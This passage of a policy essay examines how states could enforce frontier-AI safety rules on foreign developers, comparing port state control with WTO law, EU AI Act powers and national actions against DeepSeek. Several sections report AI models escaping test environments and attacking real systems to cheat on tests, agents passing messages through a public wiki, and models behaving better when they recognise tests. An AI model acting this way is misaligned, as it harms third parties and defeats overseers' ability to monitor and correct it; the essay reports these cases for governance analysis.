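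Trager and colleagues argue that such systems work, citing a fall in civil aviation accidents from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, despite a vast increase in passengers. They also report that 76 per cent of countries complied with the FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012. Neither figure is much evidence of the effect of penalties. Aircraft improved enormously over those 75 years, and a country can comply with a recommendation without reducing money laundering, which Trager and colleagues acknowledge is hard to measure.

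They also cite the treaty study by Hoffman and colleagues, but its good results were for trade and finance treaties, so it only weakly supports adding a trade penalty to a safety agreement.

### Later proposals

More recent plans tend to focus on testing models before release. A state that bans the release of untested models, including those of foreign companies, sets a market access condition, which lets a product enter only if it meets a stated standard.

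Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants a US-led standards body to vet frontier models before release and slow the industry down if necessary. The body would be based on FINRA, the private organization that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* said in July 2026 that the industry and the US administration could soon agree on something similar. If such a body's rules covered every model sold in the United States, they would bind foreign developers too.

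Other countries would start from a weaker position. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined the rules of the European Union and nineteen other "middle powers", their term for places that have no frontier developer of their own but matter as markets or rule-makers. Sixteen of the twenty have provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibited uses and incident reporting. But only 22 per cent of the provisions are in binding law. The EU already has binding duties for foreign developers, but none of the other nineteen obliges a developer to have its model evaluated.

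Several states have set up bodies to evaluate models, but almost none of these bodies can act on their findings, like port officers who can inspect a ship but can't detain it. Schwab and colleagues think that states can close many of these gaps in their own law without waiting for an international agreement. Some are trying, and Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the sample's most demanding duties for developers.

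Anton Leicht thinks that middle powers waste their effort if they try to constrain frontier developers. He argues that the United States won't accept foreign limits on its AI industry, and that EU enforcement against the big developers is politically fragile. He thinks middle powers should instead regulate how people use AI within their borders. His point about the United States is a serious objection to certifying states, because the country seems unlikely to apply for a certificate. It is a weaker objection to setting conditions on individual models, because a company can decide to meet them without its government's approval.

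People also disagree about whether such conditions would change the models themselves. Schwab and colleagues report the argument that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and write extra safety documents only for strict markets. The opposing argument is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that a separate version for each market would cost too much. If so, stricter rules in one market could improve the model everywhere, as double-hull rules did for tankers. Rules that require only documents would do little to improve the model.

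### What governments have said about outsiders

In late 2026 several governments called for international oversight of frontier AI. They said much more about what developers should do than about how to deal with countries that stay out.

Britain wants G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 presidency. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. Humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents, independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and AI should stay out of the hands of bad actors. The announcement includes no penalty for a state that refuses to join or a company that ignores the guardrails.

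Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the United States and China on board. Few outsiders would remain if both joined, but if either refused, the compact would need a way to reach that country's developers. Britain isn't preparing one yet because it is putting international agreement ahead of its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). But a treaty alone would not be enough, since in shipping a port officer detains a foreign ship under national law.

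Canada has proposed a "technology stability board". *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that the board would evaluate models before their release, but mentions no way to keep out a model that failed or was never evaluated. Prime Minister Mark Carney suggested modelling it on the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators for the G20. That board's standards don't legally bind its members, so it is a poor template for enforcement. In December, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called the need for a technology stability board urgent (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*).

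Finland and Norway launched the broadest appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), on 21 September 2026. In *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, Stanciuc (2026) describes it as a call for mandatory testing of frontier AI and possibly an international oversight body. At its launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries supported it, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). A day later, Stanciuc counted 21 countries and the European Commission.

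Even a mandatory test would bind only developers in the countries that adopted it, unless those countries also kept out untested foreign models. The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) reports that the United States was rejecting any push to regulate AI at the time, so how adopting countries treat outsiders matters.

### Goods, services and discrimination

If a group of states closed their markets to uncertified AI, an excluded country could complain to the WTO, and the first dispute would be over which WTO agreements applied. A robot with a model inside it is a good, so the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) covers it. A chatbot that runs on computers abroad and answers customers over the internet looks more like a service, which the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) would cover.

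Trager and colleagues concede that lawyers disagree about whether trade law covers AI, since states have made few specific commitments on it, but they assume for the sake of argument that it does. This assumption has some precedent. In a case about China's import rules, the WTO's Appellate Body read an old commitment on distributing sound recordings as covering distribution over the internet.

Whether AI is treated as a good or a service affects how freely a state can restrict it. Under GATS, a state's duty to open its market depends largely on which services it has promised to open, so a state that made no promise covering AI services can restrict them more easily. But GATT and GATS both generally forbid a state to treat one member's products or services worse than another's. A ban that depends on the developer's home country does this, so the states that imposed it would have to rely on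 an exception.

GATT and GATS both have exceptions for measures that are necessary to protect life or health, unless a state uses them for arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. WTO judges decide whether a measure is necessary by weighing the importance of its aim, how much it contributes to that aim and how much it restricts trade. They also ask whether a less restrictive measure was reasonably available. Trager and colleagues conclude in their appendix on trade law that import and export controls would probably pass if they followed agreed international standards and actually reduced the risks.

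That seems right for a ban on a few dangerous models, but more doubtful for a ban on every product whose supply chain includes uncertified AI. The broader ban would restrict a huge amount of trade, and the excluded country could point to the milder alternative of testing the models and barring only those that fail.

### What a dispute over shrimp says about certifying countries

The closest precedent, the *Shrimp–Turtle* case, also involved a certificate for countries. A 1989 US law restricted imports of shrimp caught in nets that could drown sea turtles. Exporting countries could be certified if they required their fishing boats to use turtle excluder devices, grids that let trapped turtles escape. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the WTO.

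The shrimp are the same whichever net catches them, so the dispute was about whether a state may refuse a product because of how foreign producers made it. An AI rule could raise the same issue if it required safe training methods or secure data centres, which a customer can't see in the finished product.

In 1998 the Appellate Body accepted that GATT's exceptions could cover a rule of this kind, but it ruled against the United States because of how officials had applied the law. They had required exporting countries to adopt essentially the same programme as the American one, whatever their conditions. They had refused shrimp from uncertified countries even if the boats had used the right device. They had also negotiated seriously with some countries but not with the four that complained. The United States then agreed to accept programmes of comparable effectiveness and tried to negotiate,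 and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised policy.

A strict system of jurisdictional certification would shut out a careful AI developer in an uncertified state, just as the United States shut out shrimp from uncertified countries even when the boat used the right device. The ruling suggests that this is the system's weakest point in law. The United States relied on the exception for exhaustible natural resources, which doesn't require a measure to be "necessary". AI controls might face a harder test, because they might have to rely on an exception that does require it.

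The obvious remedy is to let a developer from an uncertified state apply for approval of its own model. This would be safer under trade law and closer to port state control, in which officers inspect a ship whatever its flag. But lax states would have less reason to seek certification, and foreign inspectors would need the close access that Trager and colleagues wanted to avoid.

### Domestic developers and national security

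Antigua and Barbuda challenged American laws that stopped its companies from taking online bets. In 2005 the Appellate Body accepted that the laws were necessary to protect public morals. The United States still lost, because it hadn't shown that it applied the same ban to American companies that took remote bets on horse races. A state that shuts out untested foreign AI models therefore needs to test its own developers' models too. Outside the EU, none of the middle powers that Schwab and colleagues studied has a binding testing requirement.

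Governments could instead say they were protecting national security. Trager and colleagues note that GATT, GATS and the WTO's agreement on intellectual property let a state take action that it "considers necessary" for its essential security interests. This exception is probably the easiest way to defend a ban on chip exports. But in 2019 a WTO panel rejected Russia's claim that it alone could decide when the exception applied. The panel did accept that Russia's conflict with Ukraine was a real emergency in international relations. A general worry about a foreign chatbot might not qualify as one.

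Regional trade agreements can add obligations, as old shipping treaties did for ports. The United States, Mexico and Canada promised in the trade agreement they signed in 2018 not to discriminate against each other's digital products. That agreement also has exceptions, but Canada would have to rely on one to bar an American AI model.

A complaint might never reach a final ruling. Since December 2019, the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear cases because the United States blocked new appointments, so a government that loses can stall the ruling by appealing. An importing state may have more to fear from retaliation than from a judgment, much as Serdy suspected in the disputes over fishing ports.

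### No convention to enforce

When a ship from a country outside the treaty docks in Rotterdam, the officer already has detailed rules to apply, down to the litres of oil a tanker may discharge per mile. States agreed on these rules before enforcing them on outsiders. AI has no equivalent rules, and Trager and colleagues' whole plan depends on states first reaching a consensus on minimum standards.

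Existing laws classify the dangers differently. California's law on frontier models applies to those that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, a hundred times the threshold that Trager and colleagues gave as an example in 2023. It imposes duties related to "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents". Schwab and colleagues report that neither category has a direct counterpart in the EU's rules, so a developer might have to report an incident to one authority but not the other. Three-quarters of the middle powers' binding laws and regulations don't define general-purpose AI.

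Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, warned of a similar gap in a letter to G20 finance ministers on 31 August 2026. He said many jurisdictions lack effective procedures for managing the development and release of frontier models, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability*.

*Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that on 9 November governments and large AI companies pledged in Paris to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. The pledge is a start, but an inspector would also need to know which test results should keep a model off the market. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting in Miami, and these might eventually specify those results.

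States can agree on standards quickly when they want the same thing. In 1944, 52 governments negotiated the Chicago Convention, which created ICAO, in little more than a month. But Trager and colleagues point out that the great powers' interests diverge more over AI than over aviation, and that a useful standard may depend on technical secrets that the leading countries won't share. AI rules would also need frequent revision, because better training methods let developers build the same capabilities with less computation.

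Until there is an agreed standard, a country with a large market can set its own conditions and hope that others copy them, as the United States did with double hulls. It would have a weaker legal case than a port that detains a ship under SOLAS. The WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade favours rules based on international standards, though it covers only goods. Separate national rules could also conflict, and a developer that met one country's conditions might still have to start again in the next.

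## What can a market already do to a foreign AI developer?

The European Union has strong powers over foreign AI developers but has barely used them. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, test the model, tell the company to withdraw it, and fine the company. By 6 December the Commission had asked many questions but hadn't announced a formal test of any model or kept any model off the market. Most other states have no comparable law. Several have used privacy law against the Chinese developer DeepSeek instead, with mixed results.

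### Whom the EU's rules cover

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task and be built into other firms' products. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that develops such a model and places it on the market is a "provider". Article 2 covers providers "irrespective of" whether they are based in the EU, according to the copy of the act kept by ETO, a research group at Georgetown University. A provider in San Francisco or Hangzhou therefore has the same basic duties as one in Paris, even if its own government opposes the act.

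Ports claim authority over foreign ships on much the same ground, since the ships choose to come. But the EU wrote the AI Act on its own, so it is acting more like the United States when it required double hulls than like a port enforcing a treaty such as SOLAS.

Before a foreign provider places a model on the EU market, it must appoint a representative there by written mandate. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* reproduces the rule. The representative keeps the technical documents and deals with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on models. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. The provider might then look for a less demanding representative, as the *San Marco*'s owner found another surveyor, but the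 AI Office would at least know that the first one had resigned.

All providers must document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The act places further duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. It presumes such a risk if training the model took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the dangers, which include chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the AI.

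The provider of such a model must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. Developers replace their best models often, so this grace period probably covers few of the strongest models in use today.

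Providers can show that they comply by following a code of practice. According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, while Meta was the most prominent company that had not. The Commission says in its guidelines that it will trust signatories more and that other providers should expect more requests for information. Ships with a good flag similarly face fewer inspections. But a company gets the benefit of the code by signing it, without the three years of inspection results that put a flag on the White List.

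### From a question to a recall

The Commission's powers rise in steps, and most of them have a rough equivalent in port:

| In port | Under the AI Act | How close is the match? |
|---|---|---|
| Officers check the ship's certificates | The Commission requests documents and information (Article 91) | Close, though providers write most of the documents themselves |
| Officers inspect in more detail if they have clear grounds | The Commission evaluates the model if the information is insufficient or its experts raise an alert (Article 92) | Close |
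| Officers set a deadline for repairs | The Commission asks the provider to comply or to reduce a risk (Article 93) | Close |
| Officers detain the ship | The Commission asks the provider to restrict the model's availability (Article 93) | Weak, because the Commission can't hold the model |
| Ports across the region refuse the ship entry | The Commission asks the provider to withdraw or recall the model (Article 93) | Fairly close, but no fixed number of offences triggers it |

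To evaluate a model, the Commission can appoint outside experts and request access to the model, including its source code. The experts may come from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent specialists. The panel can also send the Commission a formal alert about a risk, a little like a pilot reporting that something looks wrong on a ship. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers inside AI companies, much as a seafarer can ask a port officer to come aboard.

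The European Commission's *Article 93* uses the word "request", but a provider that refuses can face a fine. The power to order a provider to reduce a systemic risk applies only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about that risk at EU level. An AI Office that never evaluates models could therefore never use this power. Restriction, withdrawal and recall don't require such a finding and need only be "necessary and appropriate".

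Before any of these measures, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition cases, in which companies often promise to change their behaviour without a formal finding that they broke the law.

The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3 per cent would be more than €9 billion. For any company with a turnover below €500 million the limit is €15 million, which could be ruinous for a small developer. Providers also risk a fine if they refuse access to a model or give misleading answers, as Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, points out. (Christoph gives a lower limit of 1 per cent for refusing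 information or access, but Article 101 of the act has only one limit.)

### Why detention has no real equivalent

Officers in Antwerp can stop a detained ship from leaving, but an AI model that serves users there may run on computers in Texas. The Commission can order the company to stop serving those users and fine it if it doesn't. That should work on a company with offices, customers and bank accounts in Europe, but a company with none of these might ignore both the order and the fine.

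Delay is also likely to hurt a shipowner more than an AI developer. A detained ship earns nothing anywhere until the owner fixes the faults, so the owner has every reason to hurry. An AI developer under investigation may be under little pressure, because it can keep selling the model in the EU until the Commission decides, and could go on selling it elsewhere even after a withdrawal.

The documents are also weaker evidence than ship certificates, because AI providers mostly assess their own models. The surveyors who certify ships can be careless, but they are at least separate from the owner. Three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell objected to self-assessment in an open letter to EU leaders. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that they want the EU to be able to check for itself what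 providers say about their test results and the computing power they use.

### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the Office's approach before then as very cooperative. Mätzler's firm represents foreign providers in the EU, so it dealt with the Office directly.

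The European Commission asked more than 30 companies to explain how they complied with copyright rules. It also asked some developers of the most advanced models about safety, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Those questions covered how they stopped people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside testers, and how they monitored a model's use after release. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, and ignoring that one can lead to a fine.

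The first round of requests, in August, may have missed OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies people were most worried about. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that they did it to cheat on the test. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. But the requests went mainly to companies that weren't already talking to the AI Office, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were. In September the Commission wouldn't say whether either had received one.

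Also that month, OpenAI confirmed that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. The company filed an incident report, but the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, wouldn't say when. The date matters because the act requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay, and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the incident for weeks. On 11 September Regnier said that the AI Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could even recall models "in extreme cases".

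Both companies then received formal questions, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported on 14 October. They had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Five days earlier, the Scientific Panel had held a special meeting about incidents in which developers lost control of their models, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*.

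By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more detail on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security. According to Uuk, the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December, citing people familiar with the matter, that the European Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

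In September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic had offered the agency access to an earlier Mythos model by June, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, so this looks like voluntary cooperation rather than an evaluation under Article 92. Port officers, by contrast, can inspect a ship without the captain's invitation.

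The investigations could also fail on a point of law. The AI Act exempts research, and the attacks on Hugging Face and the three organisations happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks properly, but lawyers doubt that the act covers them. But the exemption for testing applies before a model goes on the market, and one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was Sol, which Stan describes as OpenAI's flagship. If Sol was already on sale in the EU at the time, the exemption looks like a weaker defence.

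### Is the AI Office too slow?

The unit that evaluates models has 36 staff, according to Stan. In June the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, and these are probably mostly the same people. That is about one person for each of the more than 30 companies the office has to supervise. The workload is smaller than that ratio suggests, because only some of those companies make models with systemic risk, but testing one of those models properly could occupy a whole team of specialists. The Paris region borrows port officers from 27 national authorities, but the AI Office can't borrow specialists in the same way.

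Testing can also be hazardous. Schwab and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen cases, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. A regulator that tests such agents needs secure computers as well as skilled staff.

The office's workload is growing too. Amendments to the AI Act have made it responsible for supervising AI products that companies build on their own models, and AI within very large online platforms. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, mentioned by Christoph, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain also signed the open letter, which urges the Commission to go beyond information requests and use its full range of powers, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

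The AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues". In its guidance, the European Commission calls them a "first tool of choice" for checking compliance and helping providers improve, and it reserves formal powers for cases where talking isn't enough. The Commission held these dialogues throughout the first year of the rules.

This is a reasonable way to start, because the duties are new and nobody is sure what a good risk assessment looks like. A company can also often change a practice in weeks, while a legal case would take years. Port officers similarly let most ships with faults sail with a list of repairs instead of detaining them.

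Still, shipowners make those repairs partly because they know inspectors can detain a ship the same day. The AI Office has yet to show that a bad answer has consequences. OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary documents weren't good enough, yet the formal requests did not become public until October. Christoph argued in May that the first months of enforcement would decide whether providers treat the code of practice as a serious obligation or a gesture.

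The EU's record with online platforms suggests that its enforcement is normally slow. Its Digital Services Act began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months. The Commission imposed no fines in the first year, and it did not fine X until December 2025. Christoph thinks the early proceedings still made platforms take the law more seriously. That may be true, but AI developers can release several generations of models in two years, so a decision that takes as long might concern a model few people still use.

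### How three countries dealt with DeepSeek

In January 2025, DeepSeek, a company based in Hangzhou, released a chatbot app that quickly became one of the most downloaded in the world. It had no office in most of the countries where people used the app. Privacy regulators acted first because they already had laws that applied to foreign companies.

**Italy.** On 28 January 2025 the Italian data protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it stored the data. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. On 30 January the authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but people who had already installed it could still use it. DeepSeek was more cooperative with Italy's competition authority, which complained that the chatbot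 didn't warn users clearly enough about false answers. That case ended around the start of 2026 with binding commitments from DeepSeek to improve its warnings.

In South Korea, DeepSeek appointed a local representative in February 2025, admitted that it had partly neglected the country's privacy law, and accepted a recommendation to suspend new downloads. Existing users kept their access. In April the Personal Information Protection Commission found that DeepSeek had sent users' data, including the text they typed, to companies in China and the United States without consent. The company revised its privacy policy, and downloads resumed on 28 April, about ten weeks after they had stopped.

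**Germany.** In May 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner told DeepSeek to withdraw its app from German stores, stop sending data to China, or meet the legal conditions for sending it. DeepSeek did none of these. In June the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. The two companies then had to decide whether to remove it.

South Korea got the best result, and its method was closest to port state control. It stopped DeepSeek from taking on new business, told the company what to fix, and let it return once it had made changes. Italy's order was harsher, but DeepSeek initially denied that Italy had any authority over it. These are only three countries and one company, so DeepSeek's commercial plans may explain the difference in results better than the regulators' methods do.

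In all three countries, the app stores served as the port. Apple and Google have offices and large revenues in these markets, so a government can put pressure on them even if it can't reach DeepSeek. But removing an app doesn't close the website or stop people from running the versions of DeepSeek's models that anyone can download.

The cases also concerned privacy and consumer protection rather than dangerous capabilities. A data protection authority can ask where a chatbot sends its users' messages, but it generally has no power to keep a model off the market on the grounds that it could help someone attack a power grid.

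### What other states can do

South Korea has since passed the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires large foreign AI companies without an address in the country to appoint a local representative. The duty applies to companies with annual revenue of at least 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million), AI service revenue of at least 10 billion won, or an average of a million daily users in South Korea.

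The maximum fine for failing to appoint a representative is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. That amount is negligible for a frontier developer, so the fine alone won't persuade a reluctant company to appoint one. A representative is still useful, because the authorities have someone to question and serve with an order.

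Most of the other states that Schwab and colleagues surveyed have more limited powers. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have at least one provision in each of the four areas the survey covers, but only five have more than one in every area. Four in five of the responsible bodies have mandates older than general-purpose AI. They therefore tend to regulate the companies they already supervised, such as banks that use a model or platforms that host its output, rather than the model's developer.

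Their prohibitions are similarly limited. They concern what people do with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, so a regulator may have to wait until somebody has caused harm before acting. Port officers would have the same problem if they could penalize a ship for sinking but not for lacking lifeboats.

Such laws can still hurt a foreign developer. If a bank regulator told banks to stop using a certain model, the developer would lose customers without receiving an order itself. This may be the most practical option for a small state whose orders a foreign developer would ignore. But it works only where the customers are firms the state supervises, and it wouldn't stop ordinary people from using the model.

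### Do regulators share what they find?

AI regulators have nothing like THETIS, the Paris region's shared inspection database. Within the EU they need it less, because the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models for all 27 countries. But each country has its own authority for privacy law, which is partly why Italy and Berlin took different action against the same app. In February 2025 the EU's privacy regulators widened a joint task force on ChatGPT to cover other AI companies.

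Beyond the EU, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed how well 24 countries were prepared for the risks of advanced AI. Fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Sharing information about risks across borders was among the clearest gaps. The assessment used only public information, so it would have missed confidential contacts between governments. But such contacts are a poor substitute for a shared record, because regulators who are not included learn nothing from them.

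The EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea belong to an international network that is developing common methods for evaluating AI models and documenting the results. Ports needed similar shared methods before they could use each other's records, since a deficiency code means little unless officers everywhere use it for the same fault. In the AI network, a bad result in one country does not yet automatically prompt a closer look in another.

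AI regulators have a stronger reason for secrecy than ports do, because a detailed account of how a company protects its model could help a thief steal it, while a public report of a broken fire door harms only the shipowner. The Commission could leave out such details and still publish which duties a provider had failed to meet and the deadline for fixing them. Paris MoU officers already publish that much about every ship they inspect.

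## What could an importing state check, and what would never reach it?

An importing state can test what a released model does and demand documents from the company that sells it. The state will learn much less about how the company trained the model, how well it protects the model from theft, or what it does with unreleased models. Some AI also never passes a point where an official could stop it, because it affects the country from abroad or arrives as a file or inside another product.

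Port officers have an easier job because most of the evidence is on board the ship. An officer who wants to know whether the emergency generator works can ask the crew to start it.

### What a test can show

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June, before the company deployed it (METR 2026). METR used an API, which lets outside software send requests to a model running on the developer's computers. A foreign regulator would probably start the same way.

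METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, though it occasionally misread detailed instructions. Even these tasks didn't show the limit of its abilities. METR concluded, based partly on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic, that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

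A test like this can prove that a model is able to do something dangerous but not that it is unable to, because the testers may have set tasks that were too easy or asked in the wrong way.

The result can also go out of date overnight, because a developer can change the model behind an API, whereas a ship sails with the same hull that the officer inspected. A regulator could repeat the tests at random from ordinary customer accounts, but this works less well if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as one limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

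### What an evaluator learns from inside

A developer's own reports can be poor evidence even when their conclusions are right. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models up to Claude Opus 4.6 were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument drew on a survey of how people at the company used the model. METR criticised the survey's sample size and questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, because newer test results supported it and nobody had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. Outsiders would have no public reports of that kind to check for a model that stayed inside the company.

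Confidential documents help less than one might hope. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the risk that Anthropic's models would cause catastrophic harm by pursuing aims nobody intended. They worked for METR and used only the internal version of the August report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic said, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of their training or the company's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

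Some examples appeared only in the internal version, and they led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A foreign regulator with only the public version would probably have overestimated the monitoring.

METR then had much closer access. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but said they wouldn't be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

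According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic withheld from the public most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's evaluators agreed that the mid-July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, and also thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. A state that based its rules on such a threshold would have to decide what to do when evaluators with this much access can't tell whether a model has crossed it.

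The public and private versions of the August report also differed on this point. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just below a twofold speedup and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. The difference is small, but the public version was more reassuring.

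Sometimes the developer doesn't know what its own records contain. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests. While collecting files for METR, staff discovered a fourth case in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. METR's request seems to have helped uncover the fourth case, but no outsider could have known which transcripts to ask for.

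### Which rules can a buyer check?

Existing and proposed AI rules differ a great deal in how much a foreign regulator could check without going inside the developer:

| Rule for the developer | Visible from outside | Visible only inside |
|---|---|---|
| Make the model refuse to help with, say, a biological weapon | Its answers to testers, before and after release | How it behaves with its safeguards off |
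| Test the model for dangerous abilities | The results when testers repeat some of the tests | Bad results that the developer kept to itself |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Whether the summary exists | Whether it is accurate |
| Get a licence for very large training runs | Very little | How much computation a run used |
| Protect the model from theft | Very little | Staff access and computer security |
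| Report serious incidents | Incidents that a victim noticed | The rest |
| Monitor the models that staff use | Nothing | The monitoring system and its logs |

Mitchell found that tanker owners obeyed equipment rules much better than discharge limits. A rule about what a model must refuse resembles the equipment rules, while rules on security and monitoring are more like the discharge limits, because breaking them leaves no trace in the product. Theft and loss of control are among the dangers governments worry about most, and a regulator can't properly assess either by testing the model on sale.

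### Models that nobody sells

Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) defines internal deployment as making a model available only within the company that developed it. Apollo, which studies the risks of advanced AI, considers automated AI research one of the most consequential uses of internally deployed models.

A company's strongest model may be one it has not released, which an importing state would have no chance to check. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic had two unreleased successors to Mythos 5, and that its staff used the more capable one heavily to write software and automate engineering work. A model can also do damage abroad without being sold. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the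 July intrusion at Hugging Face mainly to a research model that OpenAI kept for internal use.

Such a model is like a tanker that passes an importing state's coast without calling at a port. The state bears some of the risk but has no product to inspect or withdraw.

### Does the AI Act cover a model kept in-house?

The EU AI Act's duties are triggered when a model is placed on the EU market. The law firm Freshfields explains that this means making it available there for the first time in a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Another law firm, Weil, concludes that purely internal use is generally outside the act.

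Under EU guidelines, using a model internally counts as placing it on the market only if the use is essential to a product or service in the EU or affects the rights of people there, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*.

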